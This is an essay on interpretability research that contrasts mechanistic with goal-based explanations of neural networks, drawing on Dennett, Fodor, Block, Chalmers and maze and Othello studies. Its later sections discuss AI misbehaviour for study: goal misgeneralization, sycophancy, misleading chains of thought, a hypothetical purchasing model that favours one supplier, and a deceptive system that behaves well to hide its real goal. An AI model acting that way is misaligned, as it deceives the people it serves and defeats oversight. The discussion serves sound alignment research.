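# Explaining the function versus explaining the agent in interpretability research

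## Two things there are to explain about a neural network

Interpretability researchers try to understand what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts automatically to improve the network's outputs. Engineers design the procedure, but as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, they do not specify what the network learns from it. Researchers have to find that out afterwards, and they can look for two kinds of explanation. A function-level explanation describes how the parts of a network turn its inputs into its outputs. An agent-level explanation accounts for a system's behaviour by what it is trying to achieve and what it takes to be true. Researchers and philosophers disagree about which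 kind interpretability research should aim for, and about whether a good enough function-level explanation would also yield an agent-level one.

Suppose a network moves a marker, one square at a time, through a grid with walls and an exit. At each step it receives a picture of the grid and outputs the probabilities of moving up, down, left and right. During training, the exit was always near the top right corner, and the network was rewarded whenever the marker reached the exit. In a new grid, the marker starts in the middle with the exit a few squares to its right, and the network moves the marker right.

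The function-level explanation of this move describes how the network's parts produce it. One group of units has a high value at the position of the exit, another has a high value at the position of the marker, and the weights after them subtract one column number from the other. When the exit's column number is larger, the probability of "right" goes up. The agent-level explanation is that the system is trying to reach the exit and takes the exit to be on the right with nothing in between.

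Suppose someone moves the exit to the left side. Both explanations predict that the marker will turn round, since the subtraction changes sign and a system that is trying to reach the exit, and registers its new place, should head left. Now suppose the exit is back in its original place and there is a wall directly to the right of the marker. The agent-level explanation predicts a detour but does not explain how the network will find one. The subtraction takes no account of walls, so if that were all the network did, the marker should bump into the wall and stay there. If the marker goes round the wall instead, the network contains machinery that the researcher did not trace and that made no difference on the first grid.

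The system can also fail the test with the moved exit by moving the marker right when the exit is on the left. Someone tracing the weights then has to look for another pathway, perhaps one that favours "right" and "up" wherever there is an opening, which would have worked well enough in training. Someone explaining the system by its aims can revise the explanation in two ways. Perhaps the system was always aiming for the top right corner rather than the exit, or perhaps it is aiming for the exit but takes it to be where it always used to be. Both explanations predict the same moves in this grid.

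Neither kind of explanation follows automatically from the other. "It is trying to reach the exit" could be true of a network that searches a map for the shortest path, one that follows the left-hand wall, or one that has memorised a great many grids. Millière and Buckner (2024) make the general point in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a pattern of inputs and outputs is poor evidence about the mechanism connecting them. Conversely, a researcher who has found the subtraction knows why this one move happened, but not whether the moves in other grids also converge on the exit. Even with a complete list of the weights, from which one could calculate every move in every grid, the researcher would still have to show that the moves are organised around bringing about some outcome, which is what goal-directedness means. Whether having an aim requires more than that is a philosophical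 question. The usual starting point is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a real counterpart to the toy example, a network that solves mazes containing a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the top right five-by-five squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to it in some mazes and to the top right corner in others. Across about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the two, three measurements of how far the cheese was from the corner and from the decision point predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending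 on the maze. This agent-level conclusion goes slightly beyond the data, because "goes to the cheese when the cheese is near" describes the same behavior without referring to goals.

### Basic terms

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with each input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. The layer that Mini and colleagues examined has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels of 16 by 16, and each channel is a coarse map of the maze.

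A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something a person can name, such as "cheese here". The word has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* lists its use for single neurons, directions in activation space, entries in a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people also use it for the thing represented, such as the cheese itself, when they mean the pattern that represents it.

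According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), the terms used for parts of a network all name things that a researcher can change directly.

A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation, such as subtracting columns. To test a proposed circuit, researchers replace the signals from everything outside it with zeros, averages or activations from another input, and check whether the model still gives the same output. This weakens the test because the circuit then runs in conditions that never occur in the intact network. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits that automatic methods had found in language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, a standard score was higher for the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well.

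A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read specific information from a network's activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that they had navigate text grids to a goal square. The probe correctly identified the contents of a cell about 70% of the time. Such success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond: with good enough instruments, one could decode the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word.

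Researchers test whether a network uses a signal by intervening on its activations and observing how the output changes. Ablation removes a signal, steering pushes it in a chosen direction, and patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. When Mini and colleagues set a single activation in a cheese-tracking channel to a high value, the network often headed for the matching part of the maze, though they could not steer it to every location.

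A policy is the rule, often probabilistic, that a system uses to choose an action in each situation. For the grid network, it is the table of four probabilities for every possible grid. This table describes the behaviour completely without reference to any aim.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. The picture-reading grid network has none, while GPT-OSS-20B writes one before it moves. The text may state a destination, but it is also an output of the network and may not describe the computation behind the move.

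### Two senses of "function", and Marr's three levels

In mathematics, a function is a mapping, in this case from grids to probabilities, while in biology and engineering a part's function is its purpose. A function-level explanation describes the mapping and the steps by which the parts produce it. It involves purpose only when someone calls a unit a wall detector and means that detecting walls is its job. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes two accounts of function in this second sense. On the causal-role account, a part's function is whatever role it plays in the larger system, so making pressure waves counts as a function of the heart. The selected-effects account ties a part's function to its history, which in biology means evolution. A network's units could have functions on either account, since training also preserves weights for their effects. But a part's purpose is not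 an aim of the whole, so having a wall detector does not make a network seek walls.

The same ambiguity applies to the three levels of the neuroscientist David Marr (1982), which people often use to sort explanations. His example is a supermarket cash register. The top level covers what the register computes and why. It computes addition, which is the right operation for shopping because buying nothing should cost nothing and the order of the goods should not change the bill. The middle level covers the representation and algorithm, for instance Arabic numerals added from the right with carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, which can differ even when the algorithm is the same, as when a child adds on paper using the machine's method.

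Marr's summary of the top level includes "the goal of the computation", which can lead people to call it the level of goals, but papers describe the level differently. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, describes it as both the input-output mapping and the goal of the system. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, also speak of a goal, but mean the desired transformation of inputs into outputs. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, start from the training objective, which for a language model is mainly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that Marr meant the mapping together with the facts about the environment that make it the appropriate one.

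The system itself need not be trying to bring about any of these. A cash register adds up a bill without wanting the total to be right, though the shopkeeper does. In the grid network, the candidates can differ. The training objective rewards reaching the exit, but the mapping the network computes may send the marker to the corner. That would still leave open whether the system is trying to reach the corner.

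Goals also matter at Marr's lower levels. What a system takes to be true must be encoded somehow, and encoding belongs to the level of representation and algorithm. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use deception as an example in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*. At the level of representation and algorithm, they ask how a model represents the intention to deceive, and at the level of implementation, they ask which parts of the network hold that representation. An agent-level explanation can therefore draw on any of Marr's levels, and finding the right level does not settle whether the system has an aim.

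### Where one looks and what one wants to explain

Researchers also divide their methods into behavioural and mechanistic. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a strict definition under which mechanistic work finds causal mechanisms among a network's intermediate representations. This excludes tests that only pair inputs with outputs. Researchers use both behavioural and mechanistic methods for both agent-level and function-level explanations.

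Saphra and Wiegreffe give a mechanistic, function-level example. A language model continues "ABABA" with "B" because some of its components locate an earlier "A" and others identify what came after it. But behaviour alone can also show how inputs become outputs. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Researchers could learn that an answer's frequency affects the count without examining the network's internals or attributing an aim to it.

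The 5,000 mazes gave behavioural evidence for an agent-level conclusion, and Arghal and colleagues also looked for mechanistic evidence. They used their probe to decode the map of the grid from the model's activations, then checked whether moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded one. On average 57.9% were, which suggests that the model is more often confused about its surroundings than aimless. Some of these matches must be luck, because on an open grid two of the four moves often bring the marker closer to a given square. Consistent with this, the figure was highest, at 88.4%, in the most open grids where mistakes occurred and lowest, at 37.4%, in the maze-like ones. Patching single layers at the kind of position where the probe reads its map also did not change the moves, so it is still unclear how much the model relies on what the probe finds.

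Williams and colleagues call opposing behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading at best, because researchers use behaviour to identify what a mechanism must explain and then to choose between candidate mechanisms. A counterfactual test, which reruns a situation with one element changed, can be behavioural or mechanistic. For example, a researcher can move the exit in the picture or edit the network's activations so that they represent the exit in a different place.

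### Confused systems and unwanted aims

For safety, the choice of explanation matters most when something has gone wrong. A marker that ends up in the wrong corner looks the same whether the system lost track of the exit or was aiming for that corner. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses the term for cases where a model has the abilities it needs to achieve the intended goal in a new situation, but behaves consistently with a different goal. If the model lacks those abilities, it is a capability failure. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that a wrong goal may be more dangerous, because a competent system can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states.

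The remedies differ too. A better map of the grid would fix the confused system, but it would help the corner-seeking one reach its corner faster. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) likewise argues that when a system plans with an internal model of the world, improving that model should reduce incompetent behaviour, but can make the system pursue the wrong goal more competently if its internal standard of reward is biased.

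Editing the activations that track the exit is one way to distinguish a system that aims for the exit but misrepresents its location from one that aims for the corner. The edit should redirect only the first. In the maze network, Mini and colleagues replaced the cheese-tracking activations with ones from mazes where the cheese was elsewhere. This changed the preferred move at the decision point in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the replacements came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. Where the move stayed the same, the network may have been heading for the corner, the new position may have called for the same move, or other parts of the network may still have encoded the cheese's true position. Mini and colleagues think such parts exist because moving the cheese itself redirected the network more strongly than any of their edits.

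## What it takes for a system to have a goal

Whether the maze network had the goal of reaching the corner or merely ended up there depends partly on what it takes to have a goal. For Dennett, a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour by attributing that goal to it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also requires an internal state that represents the outcome and causes the system to act. If a researcher searches a whole network and finds no such state, the network has no goal on Fodor's view but may still have one on Dennett's.

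### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three stances for predicting what something will do. Taking the physical stance means working out what the thing is made of and applying the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means assuming that the thing will do what it was designed to do, whatever it is made of. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if the clock is filled with liquid helium, it may not work as designed, and predicting what it will do requires the physical stance. Taking the intentional stance means working out what the thing ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. People take this stance when they play chess against a computer. They might predict that the computer will not take a knight because it knows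 that it would lose a rook by doing so and does not want to lose the rook.

The design stance and the intentional stance can lead to different predictions. The designers trained the grid network to reach the exit, so the design stance predicts that the marker will go there. If the marker keeps going to the top right corner, that prediction fails, but assuming that the network wants to reach the corner may still predict where the marker goes.

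For Dennett, any system is a believer in the full sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour. This includes chess computers and even thermostats. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that Dennett adds a rule of parsimony. We should adopt the intentional stance only where it gives predictions that the other stances cannot feasibly give, and attribute no more content than the predictions need. A thermostat cannot tell rooms and boilers from other things, so it believes only that something is too something, not that the room is too hot.

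Dennett thinks these goals are real patterns, not just a convenient way of talking. *Real Patterns* (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description that uses it is shorter than a full listing of the data. For example, sending a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if it is sent dot by dot. If every row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, a short description is enough, and if some dots are wrong, one can add a list of exceptions. A pattern can therefore be real despite a good deal of noise. With an efficient code, it takes about 420 bits to say which dots are wrong if a tenth of the dots are, and about 730 if a quarter are. If half are wrong, it takes all 900, so the description is no longer shorter than the full listing and there is no real pattern.

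Dennett then applies the test to behaviour, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. Someone can predict everything on the grid perfectly by applying the rule. In principle, someone could also build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of these cells. An observer who realised this could predict the grid's future by working out White's best move, instead of applying the rule to every cell over hundreds of thousands of steps. The observer would sometimes be wrong, since the program might play badly, but would do far less work.

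Dennett argues that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than a full listing. For some systems, talk of beliefs and desires gives a vastly shorter description of what they do. He holds that having beliefs and desires is just fitting such a description, so these systems really have them, whatever they are like inside. Most of the dispute is over whether fitting the description is all there is to having beliefs and desires, because someone who thinks that goals are internal states can accept the other premises.

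### The queen that comes out early

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) quotes the story and works out several ways the designer's remark could be true.

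The least interesting possibility is that the system stores the goal, although nobody wrote it into the program. Suppose a rule makes the system bring out its highest-rated piece in certain positions. If those positions tend to come up early, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the running system will construct the goal "deploy the queen". Cummins sets this case aside because Dennett surely meant one in which the system never constructs such a goal.

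The tendency could instead arise because the program considers the weaker pieces first and turns to the queen only if their moves score too low. If the scoring rewards aggression, which is hard to achieve in the opening, the program will turn to the queen too soon. The cause could also lie partly outside the program. The program might try to control the centre with poor tactics, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that in that case early queen deployment is really the opponent's goal.

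The program might also contain the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that even this program thinks its queen should come out. It cannot use the instruction as a premise in reasoning or reconsider it in light of evidence. It only carries the instruction out, much as a rubber band carries out "if pulled, stretch".

All four programs bring the queen out early, but a search for a stored goal would succeed only in the program that constructs one while running. Failing to find a goal therefore does not show that the designer's remark was wrong. Nor can anyone learn from the remark how to repair the program. Against weak opponents, the program with poor centre tactics would probably keep its queen at home, while the one with the explicit instruction would probably still bring it out. Lowering the reward for aggression would help only if the scoring caused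 the early queen moves. A researcher may be able to predict a network's behaviour without knowing which kind of mechanism produces it, but needs to know this to change the behaviour.

### Goals as internal states

Fodor, like Dennett, starts from the fact that people predict one another very well by talking about beliefs and desires. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), a paper in *Frontiers in Psychology*, he argues that the best explanation is that these words refer to real structures in the brain that cause behaviour. On this view, to want something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in producing action. Fodor also requires the representations to have parts that can be recombined, so that a system able to think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog.

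Dennett replies that orderly behaviour need not come from a matching order inside the system. Many small processes can produce it together, and selection can shape a system to follow a sound principle that isn't represented anywhere inside it, as birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics. He also rejects the suggestion that his patterns cause nothing. A sign reading "Free Lunch" would draw different crowds in New York and Tokyo, and what passers-by take it to mean predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of the letters does. If changing a belief reliably changes what people do, Dennett is willing to call the belief a cause.

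A harder problem for Dennett is that the same behaviour can fit different goals. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block recalls a standard example. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will take one only if they recognise it as ice cream and do not, say, have a stronger wish to avoid owing a favour. We can therefore infer a desire from behaviour only by assuming a set of beliefs and other desires. Dennett attributes the whole set at once, but two observers could attribute different sets to the same person and predict that person equally well, though they would make different mistakes. He accepts that there need be no deeper fact that makes either observer right. Fodor would say that the person's internal representations determine who is right. If a network moves a marker to the wrong corner, he would expect there to be a fact about whether it represents the corner as its target or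 misrepresents where the exit is, even if no maze ever revealed the difference.

### Block's look-up table

Block imagines that programmers write down every possible hour-long conversation in which one of the two parties always replies sensibly, and store the list in a machine. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After each further remark, it finds a conversation that matches the whole exchange so far and prints the next line of that one. For an hour, the machine can reply to anything as sensibly as a person would, but it only looks up replies. Block concludes that it has no intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

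Block was writing about intelligence, but we can adapt his case to goals. Suppose the programmers keep only those conversations in which the machine's side tries to sell the judge insurance. The machine brings up the subject, answers objections and returns to it after every digression. From the intentional stance, it wants to sell insurance, even though it contains only a list of conversations.

Block's argument allows for minds that work differently from human ones. He imagines Martians who behave just as humans do but have quite different psychological mechanisms, and he says that denying them intelligence would be crude chauvinism. His argument requires only one example of a mechanism that produces the right behaviour but plainly is not intelligent.

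A defender of Dennett could accept that the insurance machine has the goal. The machine's table is a full listing, like the 900 dots, and "it wants to sell insurance" is a far shorter description of it. The pattern is also no accident, since programmers who knew how to sell things had to pick the conversations. One might therefore say that the goal is the programmers', just as the early queen could be the opponent's idea.

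The defender can also point to the size of the table. If only ten words were possible at each point, a conversation of 100 words could go 10<sup>100</sup> ways, and the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so nobody will ever build this machine. This does not refute Block, who needs the machine only to be possible in principle. But it does mean that sensible behaviour across enough new situations is good evidence that a real network is not just looking up answers. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a direct reply to Block, instead disputes his diagnosis, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows its lack of intelligence.

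### What language models represent and what they are disposed to do

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask whether language models meet philosophers' conditions for beliefs and desires. They conclude that the models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether the models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for desires.

Much of their case for representations rests on Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Theories that tie representation to information require internal states to carry information about the world. In Othello-GPT, probes identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Fodor also requires the states to affect behaviour. When researchers edited the activations for a square, the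 model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

Goldstein and Levinstein cite different evidence for other conditions. Some theories require representations to be related to one another in the same way as the things they represent. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, matched numerical colour codes to blues after seeing examples only for reds, which suggests that it had learnt how colours relate to one another. Other theories require a history of selection, and training is similar because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors.

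The evidence is more mixed on Fodor's demand that representations should take part in something like ordinary reasoning. Researchers left a quarter of the game space out of Othello-GPT's training, and the model did equally well on games from that quarter, so it had not simply memorised games. But later work suggested that it uses thousands of narrow rules to compute its moves from the board. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that this may make its behaviour less psychological.

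None of these findings is evidence of a goal yet. Othello-GPT represents the current position on the board, but it does not need to represent winning to continue a list of legal moves. To meet Fodor's criterion, researchers would have to find a state that represents some outcome and show that it steers behaviour towards that outcome.

The best evidence of dispositions to act comes from coding agents, which break an objective into smaller ones, write code, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein list several reasons for hesitating to say that such an agent wants the tests to pass. The user supplies the goal. Each session starts without memory of the last. Training, standing instructions and the user's request all influence behaviour, with no clear ranking among them. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently.

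Some of these reasons are weaker than others. A goal does not have to originate with the system, since an employee can try to complete a task that a manager assigned. A system without memory can still have a goal, though lack of memory limits how long the goal can last, and some systems now keep memories for each user. Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem, and Goldstein and Levinstein agree. If a supposed goal disappears when someone rephrases the request, there was not much of a pattern.

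Goldstein and Levinstein consider two replies. The first is that each session may create a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. The second is that the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it does not always say what it believes. But almost any answer can look like an attempt to please, so an explanation based on pleasing the user would need to predict something that a simpler one does not. They suggest testing whether a model's strategies in games persist when the prompt changes.

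Frankish, who adopts Dennett's approach, gives language models many beliefs but only one desire. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 several questions about where the novelist Balzac married. Its answers adapted to each question in ways that he could have predicted only by supposing that it believed the wedding was in Berdychiv. But a language model has no needs, he argues, so there is no reason to think that it wants to inform or advise anyone. In his view, the desire to play a "chat game", in which a player must give cooperative replies, explains everything it does. Frankish attributes more desires to people because their talk is bound up with so much other behaviour. That reasoning now counts against his conclusion, at least for coding agents, which edit files and run programs as well as talk. The desire to play the chat game does not predict which file an agent will open next.

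Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier to settle under a representational view than under Dennett's, because researchers can inspect everything inside a network. The philosopher David Chalmers likewise proposes that interpretability research should look for a system's beliefs and desires. Dennett's approach requires a measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour, which several researchers have tried to define.

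### Whether a mechanistic description makes goals redundant

A complete description of a language model's mechanism need not make it pointless to talk about the model's goals. Some critics argue that it does, because a model just multiplies matrices to predict the next word and that describes it completely. Their argument assumes both that the mechanistic description is complete and that a complete description at one level leaves nothing for another level to explain. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* uses Marr's distinctions to reject the second assumption. We can describe a person's neurons and still have reason to say what the person wants, and nobody has explained why a description of matrices should be different. Dennett's chess player in the Game of Life illustrates the same problem with the critics' argument, because a single rule completely describes the lower level there.

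This reply removes an obstacle to saying that language models have goals, but it gives no reason to think that they do. Mechanistic findings can also still discredit the claim that a system has a particular goal. If the grid network turned out only to subtract column numbers, the claim that it is trying to reach the exit would fail because it wrongly predicts that the network will go around walls, not because the network has a mechanism.

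Some mental concepts depend on mechanism. People with aphantasia report having no mental images, yet they do well on tasks such as mentally rotating objects. Researchers usually conclude that they manage without imagery rather than that they have a different kind of imagery. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls such concepts deep and suggests that belief and desire are shallower, and so can apply to systems with very different internal mechanisms. Fodor would count belief and desire as deep. If he is right, a discovery about a network's mechanism could show that the network has no goals, even though its behaviour fits them perfectly.

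A related argument is stronger when applied to what models say about themselves. People often write about what they want and feel, so a model that learns from their writing will produce similar statements whether or not they are true of it. When the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business, the model offered to deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". Such statements are poor evidence of what a model wants. The argument does not undermine the better evidence, which is how the model acts when something gets in its way.

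### The network or the character

Murray Shanahan and colleagues propose that people should understand chatbots as playing roles. On this view, when Claude was running a shop and said it would deliver products in person wearing a blazer, it was playing a shopkeeper with a body. A reader can predict what a character in a novel will do from the character's motives without believing that the character exists. Similarly, a user can say that an assistant wants to help while leaving open whether the network wants anything. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* also considers a stronger view, which it calls "mere roleplay", that language models have no mental states, though it is useful to talk as if they did.

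The paper raises the practical difficulty that users may struggle to remember they are talking to a fiction, because companies design companion apps such as Replika to make them forget. It also raises the theoretical difficulty that role-play normally needs a player. When an actor plays an angry man, the actor's real intentions explain why the character shouts. If a network has no intentions, something else must explain why treating its character as an agent works so well.

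One possible source of a model's apparent goals is its training text, which was written by people with intentions. The paper compares this to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a story or drawing after seeing only a fragment of it. The result usually makes sense, although nobody planned it. This seems to fit models that have learnt only to continue text, which tend to drift from one voice to another. The paper finds the comparison less convincing for assistants that developers have trained further to keep a steady character, and that search the web, take in new information and work with other agents. It suggests treating these assistants as "minimal cognitive agents", which literally have beliefs and desires, but in a limited sense and to varying degrees.

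A steady character may not need a player behind it, although the comparison with actors suggests that it does. The insurance machine keeps up a character for an hour with no intentions of its own. But a table could not keep the character's behaviour sensible in situations that nobody had foreseen. A network that does so must contain something that tracks the character's situation and picks actions to suit the character's aims. For Dennett, that may be enough for a goal. Fodor could still ask whether the network represents an outcome as something to bring about, or only as something that the character would try to bring about.

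The network and the character are also not the only things that could have the goal. Frankish notes that "the model" can mean the abstract design, a copy running on a server, or the short-lived activity of one chat session. Researchers can narrow down the candidates with counterfactual tests. Suppose a company has a model negotiate with suppliers, first as a ruthless buyer and then as an easy-going one. If it pushes hard for a low price only in the ruthless role, that goal belongs to the character. If it steers the contract to the same supplier in both roles, although neither role gives it a reason to, the explanation must be something the two roles share, and the network is the obvious candidate.

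## Arguments over what interpretability should explain

Suppose a company's purchasing model keeps steering contracts to the same supplier, whatever role the company gives it. The company could ask researchers to trace the computation behind the recommendations, find out what the model is trying to achieve, predict when it will do this again, or make it stop. Interpretability researchers disagree about which of these the field should aim for. Their disagreement partly follows the philosophical one about goals, since someone who agrees with Fodor has a reason to look inside the network and someone who agrees with Dennett has a reason to watch the model in many situations. But researchers also argue from what their methods can do.

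### Explaining the mechanism

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the search for model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations of neural networks.

A model-level explanation covers only the network. For a language model, it explains why the network gives each possible next word the probability it does. It leaves out the software around the network, such as the tools it can call or the rule for picking a word from the probabilities. An explanation is ontic if the things it mentions really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives a chain of causes but isn't ontic, because there is no aether. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows a process step by step without gaps. If someone asks why a metal rod expanded, "all metals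 expand when heated" only cites a law, while "its atoms vibrated more and so moved further apart" describes a mechanism. An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

The definition excludes explanations that only cite a purpose or aim, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call telic. "The heart exists to pump blood" is telic because it mentions no valves or muscles. "The model is trying to get this supplier the contract" is also telic, so it does not count as mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still expect research on models' beliefs and desires to be useful, either in practice or as an input to mechanistic work. They only want it to have a separate name from mechanistic interpretability.

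Their framework already includes what the system takes to be true, which is part of an agent-level explanation. They say a pattern of activations represents something if it correlates with that thing, if the model uses it, and if it can be wrong. To test the last condition, researchers can patch the pattern into a run where the thing is absent and see whether the model acts as if it were present. A goal could also fit the definition if Fodor is right that goals are internal states, because researchers could trace step by step how such a state affects what the model writes.

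The restriction to the model is a bigger problem for explaining agents. The purchasing model's goal might depend on its standing instructions, or on notes it saved to a file last week. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a feature inside a network may only point to a process elsewhere in the system, and that systems, rather than models, act in the world.

Their main argument for studying mechanisms is that different computations can produce the same outputs. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if the steps in between also match. If the explanation implies activations s<sub>i</sub> at layer i, they should be close to the model's real activations x<sub>i</sub> at every layer for some stated range of inputs. The claim that the grid network subtracts column numbers would fail this test if the network had memorised its grids.

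This assumes that networks contain an orderly computation to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the assumption by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. Scientific theories keep making correct predictions about new cases, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the theories were nowhere near true. Networks also succeed on new data, so their internal structure probably corresponds to something in the world. Similarly, if a researcher's explanation of a network correctly predicts the activations at one layer after another, it is probably close to what the network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an explanation of how a network does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. They admit that other published explanations fit less well layer by layer.

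The argument gives a reason to think that a network has structure, but not that people can understand it, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge. They think the whole field depends on explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters for a network's behaviour. They offer no argument for it and invite others to prove or refute it.

Understanding each part of a network may not be enough to understand the whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare low-level explanations of networks to quantum mechanics, which does not obviously yield answers to questions in biology or social science.

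### Explaining beliefs and goals

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that the field should look for a system's propositional attitudes. These are states such as believing, wanting or supposing, directed at a proposition such as "it is hot outside". Chalmers thinks most current methods find something less than this.

One of those methods is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's activations using many units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers at Anthropic built one for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million units, about 100 of which were active at a time. One unit responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified that unit, Claude kept bringing up the bridge.

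Chalmers accepts that such units often correspond to concepts, but we cannot tell what a system thinks from a list of active concepts. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we know the whole proposition, we also need to know the system's attitude to it. A system might believe that banks often deny loans to members of some group, or have this as a goal. If a unit for the supplier's name is active in the purchasing model, the model may want the supplier to win, believe that the supplier is cheap, or be following an instruction to avoid it.

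Some units may not correspond to concepts. Anthropic's researchers found one that was active when Claude was sycophantic. Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, just as a person can. The unit might instead correspond to a goal of flattering the user, or only to a trait of the model's behaviour.

Chalmers proposes "thought logging", building a program that takes a full description of a system's computation, and perhaps of its surroundings, and lists the system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log could be infinite, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, raining or Tuesday, and so on. Chalmers would therefore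 log only the active or most important attitudes. Ideally, the log would also record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism that produces it, which would connect the two kinds of explanation.

Chalmers avoids arguments about whether AI systems have minds by using a thin sense of "attitudes", in which even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. He grants that a description of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than a list of its attitudes. But people may be unable to follow that description, and it can miss generalisations. The purchasing model might praise the supplier in one negotiation and delay a rival's bid in another. These could be quite different computations, and the goal would explain what they have in common.

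Chalmers goes through the existing methods and finds that none of them comes close to a thought log:

- Researchers have edited a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised flying to Rome to see the tower, but it did not name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome. Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would have made the connection. The method also handles only one fact at a time, which the researcher has to choose in advance.
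- To train a probe, researchers need examples where they already know whether the proposition is true. This is easy for the squares of an Othello board and hard for most other things.
- Sparse autoencoders can reveal concepts that nobody was looking for, but they do not generally show how those concepts combine into propositions.
- A chain of thought already consists of sentences, some of which may state goals. However, it often gives false reasons for what the model does and leaves out important ones.

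Goals are a particular problem because most of these methods look for something like belief, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes to goals without independent information about what the goals are. A researcher can check whether a square on the board is black, but has no comparable way to check whether the purchasing model wants the supplier to win, since that is what the researcher is trying to find out.

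In 2023, some AI safety researchers proposed looking for goals directly, without trying to log everything else. They argued that behaviour cannot establish a deceptive system's goals, because such a system will behave well as long as it thinks this serves its real goal. They defined an objective as the criterion a system uses internally to select actions. If the system's target is a piece of cheese whose position varies, the criterion must include information about where the cheese is, and a probe might find that information.

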